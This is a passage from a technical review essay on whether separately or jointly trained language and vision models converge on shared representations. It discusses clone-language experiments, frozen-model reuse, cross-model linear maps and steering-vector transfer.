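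In the 1-billion-parameter model, the performance loss from having eight clones stayed high while parallel text made up as much as a quarter of the training data, but roughly halved when the share reached one half. With two clones, more parallel text made the result slightly worse.

Other interventions also worked better with more clones. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, strong weight decay combined with 75 per cent parallel text greatly reduced the performance penalty from six clones but not from five. Weight decay had almost no effect without parallel text. Another method directly rewarded the model for giving a passage and its copy similar representations in the middle layer. It removed about 84 per cent of the penalty with eight clones, 26 per cent with four and none with two. A version that compared each passage with many more alternatives removed 43 per cent with two clones.

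Howe and Wingate ran most of these experiments only once and used passages of just 64 tokens, so the exact thresholds may not be reliable. The main result is better supported because it appeared at all six model sizes.

They also argue that small models keep English and Chinese almost completely apart early in training. They found that a joint model performed almost equally well whether it used one vocabulary for both languages or two separate ones. But English and Chinese share few words, so separating their vocabularies might change little even in a network that shared concepts between them. The comparison supports their conclusion only if separate vocabularies prevent sharing between real languages, and in the BERT experiments separate vocabularies did not prevent it.

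The BERT experiments also produced a very different result for clones. When K and colleagues trained a model on both English and Fake-English, then on XNLI in Fake-English, it scored 78.0 per cent in that language and 77.5 per cent in English. Dufter and Schütze's results suggest this happened because BERT's special tokens, position embeddings and random replacements connect the languages, and because both corpora may have contained the same articles. Howe and Wingate's models had neither learned position embeddings nor random word replacements, so they had much less to connect the clones.

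### Real languages with and without translations

Real multilingual corpora usually contain some translations, and many developers add more, hoping to encourage sharing. To test whether this works, Leino and Tiedemann (2026, *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, about 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. Parallel sentences made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data.

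The four models shared about the same amount between English and Finnish. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60 per cent of neurons carried little or no information about whether a text was English or Finnish, regardless of the amount of parallel data. The researchers also compared translated sentences using a correlation score, which was about 0.7 in all four models. Because the score ignores any invertible linear change of coordinates, it does not show that the models represent English and Finnish along the same directions.

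An intervention gives more direct evidence. While the models were continuing English stories, the researchers added a vector for the difference between Finnish and English to their activations. The models switched to fairly fluent Finnish and usually wrote something related to the story. Another AI model rated the coherence of the continuations on a scale from 1 to 4. These scored lower than ordinary continuations of Finnish stories, by 0.58 points when the training data contained no parallel sentences and by 0.57 points when it contained 5 per cent. Parallel data seemed to help only early in training.

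These models shared concepts between two very different languages, although Howe and Wingate's models of similar size failed to merge identical languages. Finnish and English text have names, numbers and punctuation in common. English was also dominant, and having a dominant language helped in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments with clones. Leino and Tiedemann point out that their supposedly monolingual web text may have contained some translations. Any of these could have provided the initial connection that Howe and Wingate's identical languages lacked.

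### Grammar in a second language

*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for sharing through a model's predictions instead of its activations. English speakers can say "the cook shows a hat to the boxer" or "the cook shows the boxer a hat". After hearing one of these constructions, people are more likely to use it themselves, an effect psychologists call structural priming. In bilingual people, the effect can carry over to their other language.

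A language model shows the effect if a Dutch sentence of one type becomes more probable after an English sentence of the same type. For two constructions A and B, Arnett and colleagues calculated

P(target A | prime) / [P(target A | prime) + P(target B | prime)]

and checked whether it was higher after a prime of type A than after one of type B. The two targets have the same meaning, so the comparison mainly tests how the grammar of the first sentence affects the second.

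Sixteen small models were each trained on English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Each model learned one language for the first half of training, then either a mixture of both or only the new language. The amount of text in each language was controlled, so differences between language pairs could not simply reflect corpus size.

In the models that learned from a mixture, an earlier sentence in any of the four other languages affected the grammar that the model expected in English. English sentences affected the other languages less consistently, whichever language came first in training. The models that switched completely to a new language became much worse at the old one, but those trained on English and Dutch or English and Spanish still showed priming. Priming was less reliable with Polish and Greek, which are less similar to English.

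Priming shows that information from a sentence in one language can affect predictions in another, which would not happen if a network processed the two languages independently. It does not show how abstract that information is, because a model might, for example, reproduce the order in which the recipient and the object appear without having a general representation of the construction.

### Images and text without pairs

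Images and text have even less in common on the surface than two languages do. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could benefit from sharing weights between images and text without seeing any pictures paired with captions. Their Unpaired Multimodal Learner converts images and text into vectors with separate encoders, then passes the vectors through the same network.

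They give a mathematical reason why this could help. Suppose that one unknown number θ, perhaps the typical size of a dog, affects both images and text. Ten images that each measure θ with an error variance of 1 give an estimate with variance 1/10. Ten unrelated sentences with the same error variance add the same amount of information, so the combined estimate has variance 1/20. The sentences don't need to describe the images, because both provide information about θ.

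This theory assumes that we know how each image and sentence depends on θ. A network has to learn this, and the clone experiments show that it can fail. Each clone contains exactly the information needed to predict the other, but a network that does not know which words match cannot easily combine the two clones.

In practice, sharing weights helped a little. In experiments without labels, training on text as well as images improved the network's representations of images on all eight tests. The gains ranged from about 0.4 percentage points in recognising textures to 3.6 in detecting sarcasm. They were larger when classifiers had only one labelled image of each class, where average accuracy rose from 45.5 to 51.4 per cent. In these one-image experiments, however, the images and texts shared class labels, which gave the network information about which images and texts corresponded.

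Text on unrelated subjects did not help, so the gains did not come simply from more training. Gupta and colleagues also found individual neurons that responded similarly to a video clip and to the words spoken in it. For some neurons, the correlation between the two responses was well above the highest in an untrained network, and it increased during training.

The common weights may not account for these connections by themselves. The images and words probably came from the same clips, even though the network did not see them as pairs. Dufter and Schütze found that BERT shared much less between clones when each came from a different half of the text. Other researchers had also already trained the encoders separately on images and on text. If those encoders arranged dogs, cats and cars in similar ways, the common network had a much easier task, and its success might depend on convergence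 that already existed between the encoders.

### Does a shortage of capacity cause sharing?

Hinton's argument from economy predicts that a network shares when it lacks the capacity to learn everything separately. The experiments give it mixed support.

| Change | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| BERT model with vectors 12 times as long | Multilinguality score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 | Dufter and Schütze |
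| 12-layer BERT model enlarged from 4 million to 283 million parameters | Gap between Fake-English and Russian accuracy fell from 18.9 to 14.2 points | K and colleagues |
| BERT model deepened from 1 to 24 layers, with about the same number of parameters | The same gap fell from 21.6 to 11.3 points | K and colleagues |
| Model enlarged from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters | Clones imposed a cost at every size | Howe and Wingate |

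Dufter and Schütze's result fits the argument, especially since the larger model shared nothing once they removed the other connections between the languages. But they trained it on a very small corpus, which it could almost memorise. K and colleagues used much more text and found that larger models transferred the task to Russian slightly better, although some of this improvement may have come from learning Russian better. Changing the depth of a model at a fixed size made more difference than changing its size.

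Howe and Wingate's results are harder to explain with this argument. Training did not merge the clones in their smallest models, even though those models had the least capacity to spare and the redundancy made their predictions clearly worse. A shortage of capacity makes a shared solution more valuable, but it does not ensure that gradient descent can reach that solution from random starting vectors.

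The number of languages may also matter. Schäfer and colleagues found that a model trained on two equally common clones needed more text in each clone than an English-only model to reach the same perplexity. A model trained on ten clones needed only about 60 per cent as much text in each clone as the English-only model. They suggest this is because ten languages put more pressure on the network's capacity. The neural race would predict the opposite, because with ten languages, single-language documents link a smaller share of the possible language pairs.

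But some of the gain may not have come from sharing. The English-only comparison model trained for a tenth as many steps, with ten times as much English text in each. A model can learn more from the same text when its updates are smaller and more frequent. Howe and Wingate's experiments with parallel text are better evidence that the number of clones matters, because they compared models with the same number of clones.

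In the earlier weight-decay example, sharing saved more as languages were added. Howe and Wingate found an effect in the same direction. Weight decay helped with six or eight clones but not with five. The example does not explain why the change was so sudden or why it also required parallel text.

### When sharing is evidence of matching structure

Networks in these experiments often failed to share even between identical languages. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptic's argument, which assumes that joint training nearly always produces sharing, whatever the languages are like. It also means that when a multilingual model does share concepts, something about its data or training must have made this possible.

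That does not by itself make sharing better evidence for convergence. In the common-cause example, the strength of this evidence also depended on s, the probability of sharing without matching structure. Clones have perfectly matching structure, so they show only that the probability of sharing with matching structure can be lower than the 0.9 assumed there. If that probability is 0.5 and s is 0.1, observing sharing would raise the probability of convergence from 0.50 to about 0.77. If s is also 0.5, observing sharing would leave the probability of convergence at 0.50.

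Several results suggest that s is the lower of the two. BERT transferred less after K and colleagues scrambled the word order, priming was less reliable between less similar languages, and unrelated text did not improve representations of images. But scrambled text is also harder to learn from, and even Greek and English have a lot of structure in common. Comparing two equally learnable languages with no matching structure would measure s directly, but no experiment here does this.

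Some causes of sharing inside one model don't apply to separately trained models, such as an English-only model and a French-only one. Common position embeddings can bring two languages' representations together inside one BERT model, and a dominant language can form weights that the other language then uses. Sharing in a multilingual model therefore partly reflects structure in its data and partly results from its design.

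### Redundant copies can still converge

Suppose we train one network only on the first clone of English and another only on the second. The token numbers are arbitrary labels, and the vectors for both sets of tokens start at random. Training the second network is therefore equivalent to training on English again, so the two networks should converge as much as any two English models trained on similar text.

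Wu, Conneau and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They trained two English models on the same data from different random starting weights, and one joint model with separate input vectors for two copies of English. They measured the CKA between representations of English sentences and their paraphrases. CKA was only slightly lower between the separate models than within the joint one.

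A network trained on both clones may still not share concepts between them. In Schäfer and colleagues' balanced model, the vectors for a word and its copy were almost perpendicular on average, as in the constructed model H, which kept English and French in different coordinates. So sharing within one model can fail in the case where we have most reason to expect separate networks to converge.

In the earlier illustration, observing a multilingual model that does not share halved the probability of convergence, but only because failures to share were assumed to be rare. The clone experiments suggest that these failures are much more common, even when separate networks would converge, so observing one is weaker evidence against convergence than the illustration implied. For example, if a failure had a probability of 0.4 with convergence and 0.5 without it, observing one would reduce the probability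 of convergence only from 0.50 to 0.44.

For real languages, a failure to share might still reflect a difference in structure. Comparing the shapes of the two languages' representations inside the joint model could help check this. Low cosine similarity with high CKA would indicate two copies of the same structure, while low scores on both would give more reason to doubt that separate models would agree. Schäfer and colleagues, and Howe and Wingate, measured the alignment of their clones by cosine similarity, which would be low in both cases.

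## Frozen models reused for another language or modality

Training a network only on English does not reward it for arranging its concepts to suit French. Researchers can freeze such a network's weights and train only a map that converts French text, or images, into vectors the network can process. If the frozen weights work well on these new inputs, the reason cannot be that the original training pushed the network to reuse the same concepts across languages or modalities.

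Training the map brings back reuse pressure, though, because the frozen weights can't change and training can reduce errors only by making the new inputs fit them. A flexible map might create a match between two kinds of data where none existed. How strongly these experiments support convergence therefore depends on how much the map could have learned by itself.

### New word vectors for an English model

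Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, reused an English BERT model for 14 other languages:

1. They trained the model on English Wikipedia.
2. They froze its layers and trained a new set of token vectors on Wikipedia text in one other language, using the same training tasks as before.
3. They put the English token vectors back and trained the layers on an English task, keeping the vectors fixed.
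4. They swapped in the other language's vectors and tested the model on the same task in that language.

The procedure uses no translations, and the layers' weights change only during training on English. For comparison, the researchers trained joint models on English and one other language, with a separate vocabulary for each language. They tested the models on XNLI and on XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions that a model answers by marking a passage in a paragraph. The averages below include English.

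| Model | XNLI accuracy (%) | XQuAD score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on two languages | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Frozen English layers, new token vectors | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, with new position vectors and noise in step 3 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| The same, with adapters as well | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Separately trained word vectors, rotated to fit English | 60.1 | 39.5 |

On XNLI, the best frozen model scored within 1.1 points of the jointly trained model, so most of the transfer on this task does not require joint training. Models can solve some XNLI questions from superficial word cues, so Artetxe and colleagues created XQuAD as a harder test. On XQuAD, the frozen model matched the joint model only with adapters, which are small trainable modules between the frozen layers. The adapters were trained on text in the other language, so that version did not rely on English weights alone.

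The mapping from tokens to vectors is also very flexible. With 32,000 tokens and 768 numbers per token, training could adjust about 25 million numbers, and it ran for as many steps as the original English training. Training could therefore place each token's vector wherever the English layers would process it best.

The constructed models P and Q differ in whether "dog" is nearest to "cat" or to "car". Suppose we freeze an English-only version of each and learn the French vectors afterwards. Training could place "chien" at (2, 1) in P and at (2, −1) in Q, and the transfer would succeed perfectly in both. Success shows that weights learned from English are useful for French, which is evidence of matching structure, but it does not show how a French-only model would have arranged the same words.

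The rotated word vectors are closer to a test of convergence, because each language's vectors were learned separately and rotating them doesn't change the distances among them. They also gave the worst results. But they represent each word without its context, and rotations work much better between the sentence representations of monolingual language models.

None of the study's four main kinds of model had frozen layers with random weights. Such a control would help show how much of the transfer depended on what the layers had learned from English.

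### Pictures through one linear map

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues connected images to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. They froze both GPT-J and an image encoder, then trained a single linear map between them to raise the probability GPT-J gave to the correct caption for each picture.

The image encoders being compared had seen different amounts of language during training. BEIT had learned only to predict hidden parts of images, NF-ResNet50 had learned to sort photographs into named classes, and CLIP had learned to match images with full captions. The caption score in the table is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same picture. The last column shows how often GPT-J named the right animal in photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

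| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Correct animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | None | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet50 | Class labels | 36.2 | 43 |
| BEIT, trained further on class labels | Class labels | 51.0 | – |
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 59 |

CLIP's high score is weak evidence for convergence, because its training on captions had already fitted its image vectors to language. The results for BEIT, which was trained only on images, are more relevant. GPT-J, which was trained only on text, wrote much better captions from BEIT's vectors than from those of an untrained network, so the two models have something in common.

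The similarity between the image and language models seems fairly coarse. When GPT-J named the wrong animal from BEIT's vectors, it usually chose a related one, and the wrong and correct animals shared an average of 62 per cent of their listed properties. BEIT grouped animals by features such as habitat and flippers, while the encoders trained with labels or captions grouped them by kind. Merullo and colleagues also found that BEIT's own representations distinguished fine categories poorly, so the linear map does not fully explain the errors. Training BEIT on class labels more than doubled its caption score.

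Some of the success came from GPT-J's knowledge of language. If it recognises a beach, it may also mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. In a test with questions about pictures, GPT-J answered 37.0 per cent correctly without seeing any picture. With pictures, it answered 31.7 per cent correctly using BEIT as the encoder, 39.2 per cent using NF-ResNet50, and 37.4 per cent even with an untrained encoder.

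### How much a map can learn

A linear map is simpler than a table of new word vectors, but it can still learn a lot. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers and GPT-J's have 4,096, so the map between them has about 4.2 million weights. A linear map from a d-dimensional space can send any d independent vectors exactly to any targets, even random ones, so tests on new examples matter even more than they do for rotations.

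Merullo and colleagues trained on a large set of captioned images and tested on different ones, so memorising pairs could not explain their results. As a further control, they trained the same kind of map on the same captions with untrained encoders, which scored only about 5. The map could not learn to describe pictures without a trained encoder.

This control does not show that the image and text models have similar geometry, because a linear map can turn P into Q exactly even though their CKA is low. A successful linear map shows that two models encode some of the same information in an easily extracted form, which is less than cross-model convergence requires.

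A more flexible map between two models is weaker evidence that they share concepts. *ClipCap* (2021) describes a system that connects CLIP to a frozen GPT-2 through a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The vectors it feeds to GPT-2 do not correspond to meaningful text. Training has adjusted them to make GPT-2 produce captions, so the map seems to steer GPT-2's output as well as translate CLIP's representations.

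Two further controls can help show whether a map translates between existing concepts or learns the connections anew. If the two spaces already match, the map should need few paired examples, because a small number are enough to find the right orientation. It should also work for concepts absent from the data used to fit it. If a map fitted without any pictures of dogs still lets a language model name dogs in pictures, that connection cannot have been learned directly from the fitting data.

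### Aligning images and text with few pairs

In *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the few-pairs test to two frozen encoders, DINOv2 for images and Sentence-BERT for text. For one set of captioned photographs, they used only 100 matched pairs, plus about 10,000 images and captions with no information about which belonged together.

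They began by describing the neighbourhoods within each modality. Imagine a walker who starts at one photograph and repeatedly moves to another, usually a similar one. If Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between photographs i and j, the probability of moving from i to j is

Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ

The walker tends to stay among pictures of dogs for a while before reaching pictures of buses. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix (after a trivial one that is the same for every picture) capture such large-scale groupings and give each picture new coordinates. Yacobi and colleagues trained one network to compute these coordinates for images and another to compute them for captions, without using any image-caption pairs.

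If the two encoders group dogs, buses and so on similarly, the two sets of coordinates should have similar shapes. They may still differ in orientation, so the researchers used the 100 pairs to fit linear maps that align them. A small network then made the overall distributions of image and text vectors more alike, without using pairs.

The test was to search 400 new images for the one that matched a caption. The table shows how often the matching image was among the ten closest to the caption, which would happen 2.5 per cent of the time by chance.

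| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| New coordinates, no pairs | 4.25 |
| Original vectors, aligned with 100 pairs | 7.75 |
| A network trained on the same 100 pairs | 12.20 |
| New coordinates, aligned with 100 pairs | 31.50 |
| The same, with the final adjustment | 33.25 |

The 100 pairs were far more useful once the groupings were known from the unpaired data. The new coordinates are easier to align partly because they have fewer dimensions than the original vectors, but when Yacobi and colleagues reduced the dimensions with an autoencoder instead, success fell almost to chance.

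This is better evidence for convergence than a linear map trained on a large set of captions, because much less of the connection can be learned from 100 pairs. The encoders also learned their representations separately, whereas joint training on unpaired data passes both modalities through shared weights. The agreement was still limited, since the correct image came first only about 5 per cent of the time. The images and captions also came from the same collection, so they covered a similar mix of scenes. Groupings might match less well between unrelated collections.

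### What LLaVA and SALMONN may have inherited

Some of the evidence for the semantic hub hypothesis comes from language models extended to handle other kinds of input. Wu and colleagues studied LLaVA, which accepts images, and SALMONN, which accepts audio. Both have a text model at their core and learned to process the new input through further training.

LLaVA's middle layers represented pictures from a set of 1,000 photographs as more similar to their own captions than to other captions. Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and used the logit lens to find the closest word to each patch. In some middle layers, that word was the correct colour more than 20 per cent of the time. SALMONN similarly represented sounds as closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels.

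Wu and colleagues point out that these models were not directly trained to represent matching images and text similarly. The similarity emerged from learning to predict text. But Merullo and colleagues trained their linear map in the same way, and it learned to convert image vectors into a form that a frozen text model could use. If a text model already has a region of its space for "red", an adapter can reduce its errors by mapping red image patches there.

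The shared space in LLaVA and SALMONN may therefore be mostly a text model's space that training has fitted images or sounds into. That would explain why representations in the middle layers are close to English words. The result would also be weak evidence that images lead a network towards the same concepts as text, because text would already have determined most of the space's structure. If the image encoder had learned from captions, as CLIP did, part of the match would have existed before the encoder was connected to the text model.

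Training the language model further makes the result harder to interpret, because its weights can then adapt to images while the image inputs are being adapted to it. The system no longer tests what the model learned from text alone. A comparison with a model whose text weights stayed frozen could show how much of the similarity depends on the language model adapting to images.

Wu and colleagues also tested Chameleon, a model designed from the start to process images and text together. It too gave pictures and their captions similar representations. For an image with two colours, the researchers replaced the activations for one colour with the output vector for another colour's name. At the best layer, Chameleon then reported the new colour, and still named the unchanged one correctly, more than 80 per cent of the time. Chameleon is less likely to have inherited these shared representations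 from a finished text model, but training on images and text together again creates pressure to reuse the same representations for both.

### Moving directions between language models

Trained maps can also connect two language models directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran text through the first part of one model, mapped the activations into a second model and used the second model to finish the prediction. The map was linear plus a constant shift. They trained it mainly to reproduce the second model's activations and did not reward correct predictions, so it had less chance to learn the task.

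The combined model mapping from the small version of GPT-2 to the medium one had a prediction error of 3.08 (lower is better). The small model alone scored 3.07 and the medium one 2.77, so the map preserved almost all of the small model's ability. Mapping worked less well for Google's Gemma 2. The combined model from the 2-billion-parameter version to the 9-billion one scored 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the models alone. The models in each pair came from the same family and learned from the same data, so these results provide little evidence about models with different training.

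In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2 by moving steering vectors between the models. Steering vectors are directions like the difference between "Good" and "Bad" that Wu and colleagues added to Llama-3's activations. In the simplest version, a steering vector for happiness is the average difference between a model's activations for happy and sad prompts.

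To move a vector between models, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear map T to the activations of both models on the same texts. In their main experiment, these were the texts that defined the concept. This nearly guarantees success if the fit is good. Let aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ be the source model's activations for the happy and sad prompts in pair i, and let bᵢ⁺ and bᵢ⁻ be the target's. If T maps each a exactly onto the matching b, then

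(1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) T = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ⁺ − bᵢ⁻)

The right-hand side is the target model's own steering vector. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, an exact fit is usually possible even if the two models represent happiness in unrelated ways.

A fairer test is to fit the map on texts about another concept, which Huang and colleagues also did. An AI model rated the happiness of the resulting text from 0 to 10:

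| Source and target | No steering | Map fitted on happiness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 5.56 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

The fairer map kept nearly all of the effect in two of the six cases and almost none in two others. Some other concepts transferred better. For example, a transferred vector for preferring immediate rewards raised the probability of such answers in Llama 3.1 from 62 per cent to 87 or 88 per cent, close to the 91 per cent from Llama 3.1's own vector. But the texts for that concept and the texts used to fit the map both consisted of two-choice questions, so the shared format may have helped.

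Huang and colleagues also tried random maps and, for the two Llama models, no map at all. Neither worked reliably, so the effect did not come from adding just any vector. However, these controls cannot show whether a trained map translates or learns anew, because a random map has not learned anything. *PRISM* (2026) describes a design that addresses this by fitting the map only on neutral inputs, after reducing each model's activations to their main directions of variation. This keeps examples of the transferred behaviour out of the fitting data and limits how much the map can learn.

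*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) tested whether a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear map, could map one model's activations for a whole question to another's. For 20 questions not used in training, the network found the target model's matching representation 45 to 50 per cent of the time for three pairs of models. Chance was 5 per cent, and untrained networks scored 5 to 15 per cent. A fourth pair, whose target model reads text in both directions, scored at chance.

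Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped activations while the target model was writing, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more closely than it resembled 19 other questions. Control trials used the activations for a different question. For Qwen2 and Microsoft's Phi-3, the text matched the correct question in 23 per cent of trials, compared with none of the control trials. The two pairs that targeted Mistral-7B produced no matches with the correct activations.

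The positive result is only 7 successes in 30 trials, which were not fully independent because they consisted of ten questions run three times each. The successful texts were only loosely related to the questions. For example, when given the activations for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

The failures with Mistral are not strong evidence against convergence either, because the same maps had identified its matching representations at rates well above chance. The activations may have been inserted at the wrong layer, or changing them at one position may not have been enough to affect the text. So a map can find similarities between two models that are hard to use for controlling them.

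## Separately trained models of different languages

An English-only model and a French-only model share no weights, so pressure to reuse weights across languages cannot explain a match between them. Researchers can measure how much similarity shared weights add by training a third model on both languages and comparing the results.

### Word vectors

The earliest tests used word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. A small network learns them by predicting which words occur near one another. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish vectors separately, then looked for a matrix W that minimised

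Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector for an English word and zᵢ is the vector for its Spanish translation. They fitted W to the 5,000 most frequent English words and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors learned from billions of words, the correct translation was the nearest Spanish vector for 53 per cent of the test words and among the nearest five for 75 per cent. From English to Vietnamese, the figures were only 10 and 30 per cent. This was partly because the Vietnamese vocabulary contained many synonyms, and only an exact match with the dictionary counted.

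W could stretch the space as well as rotate it, so these successes did not require the two languages to have the same geometry. But in later studies reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, rotations usually worked better than unrestricted matrices. This result is closer to the claim of cross-model convergence, because a rotation leaves all the angles between word vectors unchanged.

If two languages have almost the same geometry, it should even be possible to find the rotation without a dictionary, by matching the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) compares a method that does this with a simpler one that uses words spelled the same in both languages as a small dictionary. The table shows how often each method found a correct translation of an English word.

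| Language | No dictionary (%) | Identically spelled words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

The near-zero scores exaggerate the differences between languages. One rotation translated 43 per cent of the Greek test words, but the method without a dictionary usually failed to find it. Even with the identical words, though, Finnish scored much lower than Spanish. Without a dictionary, Spanish also fell to almost zero when the English and Spanish text came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when the two sets of vectors came from different training algorithms.

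Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, found that word vectors match less closely between more distantly related languages. But languages distant from English often have less text to train on, which could also explain the weaker match. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, separated the two explanations by training Spanish vectors on as little text as some rarer languages have.

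A word scores 1 when its correct translation is the nearest vector, one half when it is the second nearest, and so on. With all of Wikipedia, the average was 0.572 for Spanish and 0.066 for Quechua, a language of the Andes. Cutting the Spanish text to about 400,000 words on the same topics as the Quechua text lowered the Spanish average to 0.081. Even English vectors from a small corpus did not align well with English vectors from a large one. Much of the apparent effect of language was therefore due to a shortage of data. Some of the effect remained, since Spanish still scored 0.129 higher than Basque when the amount of text and its topics were matched and word endings were removed.

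*Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) compared joint and separate training on the same text. The table shows how often the nearest English vector was the correct translation on one of the paper's two tests.

| Language paired with English | Joint training (%) | Separate training and a map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 70.6 | 65.3 |
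| Spanish | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| Italian | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| Finnish | 65.2 | 26.3 |

Joint training also made the geometry of the two languages more similar, most of all for Finnish. However, the joint method, unlike the separate one, used a corpus of translations in which a program had matched the individual words. It trained each word to predict the neighbours of its translation as well as its own, which directly encourages the two words to have similar vectors. These results therefore show the combined effect of joint training and translations, and joint training alone would probably have a smaller effect.

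### Monolingual BERT models

A language model represents the same word differently in different sentences, so its geometry could vary more between languages than that of fixed word vectors. Wu, Conneau and colleagues, who showed the importance of shared layers in bilingual BERT models, also trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They then aligned the English model with each of the others using Procrustes rotations.

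For whole sentences, they fitted each rotation on 10,000 translated sentences and tested it on a different collection. The nearest vector belonged to the correct translation often enough to surprise them, although a specialised system trained on millions of translations did better.

They also tested whether a rotation lets one model use what another has learned:

1. They froze the first few layers of the English model and trained new layers on top of them to do a task in English. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. The other was to work out the grammatical structure of a sentence.
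2. They replaced the frozen English layers with the matching layers of, say, the Chinese model.
3. They rotated the Chinese model's activations to fit the English coordinates and passed them to the new layers.
4. They tested the combination on the same task in Chinese, which the new layers had never seen.

The combined models did fairly well, especially when they were joined in the middle layers. Bilingual models did better, except at analysing French grammar, and had a larger advantage with names. The researchers suggest that grammatical information is easier to align with a simple map, while information about particular people and places needs a more explicit connection between the languages.

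They then used CKA to compare the geometry of translated sentences. Similarity was only slightly higher within a bilingual model than between two monolingual ones, and both scores were higher than in comparisons with an untrained network. The difference between bilingual and monolingual models was smaller for more distant languages. For English and Chinese, sharing weights added little to the similarity that separate training produced.

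If reuse pressure were the main cause of similar geometry, removing the shared weights should have lowered these scores much more. But CKA ignores rotations, so it cannot detect the benefit of representing both languages in the same coordinates. The bilingual models' advantage on the two tasks shows that a small difference in CKA can accompany a useful difference in ability.

Joint training made the most difference for the distant language in Ormazabal and colleagues' study, but the least for distant languages in the bilingual BERT models. The most likely reason is that the BERT models had to infer which words and sentences corresponded, while the joint word vectors were trained on matched translations. Sharing weights may do little to make two languages' geometry more similar unless something in the data connects the languages.

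All the monolingual BERT models were trained on Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. This overlap may have made the models more alike than models trained on unrelated text would be. The overlap matters because a mismatch in subject matter alone made one method of aligning English and Spanish word vectors fail.

### The same steps in English and Chinese

Two models could also agree in how they carry out a task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, studied sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found how GPT-2 does this using attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's:

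1. Some heads detect that "Susan" appears twice.
2. Others stop the later heads from attending to "Susan".
3. The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Researchers call a set of components that work together like this a circuit. Zhang and colleagues first looked for it in BLOOM, a multilingual model, using 50 English and 50 Chinese examples. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution. The correlation between the English and Chinese frequencies was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the frequencies for the English examples and those for an unrelated English task, forming the past tense. Some heads are probably useful for almost any task, so the difference between the two correlations is more informative than the 0.72 alone.

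They then compared the English version of GPT-2 with CPM, a Chinese-only model with the same architecture and number of parameters. Heads in the same position in the two models do not correspond to each other, so they compared what the heads did. Both models had heads for all three steps, arranged in nearly the same circuit.

Unlike CPM, GPT-2 had heads that lowered the scores of the names. CPM had heads that suppressed the repeated name by a more direct route. CPM was also less accurate, preferring the correct name to the other one 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for GPT-2.

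The two models were trained separately, so shared weights cannot explain why their circuits are so similar. A shared architecture might, because attention heads are well suited to finding repeated tokens and copying other tokens, and there may be few efficient ways to combine them for this task. The task depends on which name appears twice and hardly at all on what the names mean, so two models could use the same circuit while arranging their concepts as differently as the constructed models P and Q. The result is good evidence that separate models can learn the same procedure, but little evidence about the geometry of their concepts.

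Where languages differ, a model may need extra components for one of them. Chinese verbs, for example, do not change form for the past tense. In the multilingual model Qwen2, removing some processing in the last few layers reduced the proportion of correct top answers for English past-tense verbs from 58 to 18 per cent, but the Chinese figure only from 25 to 24 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with monolingual models. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed a broader comparison that would use sparse autoencoders to match individual features between monolingual models.

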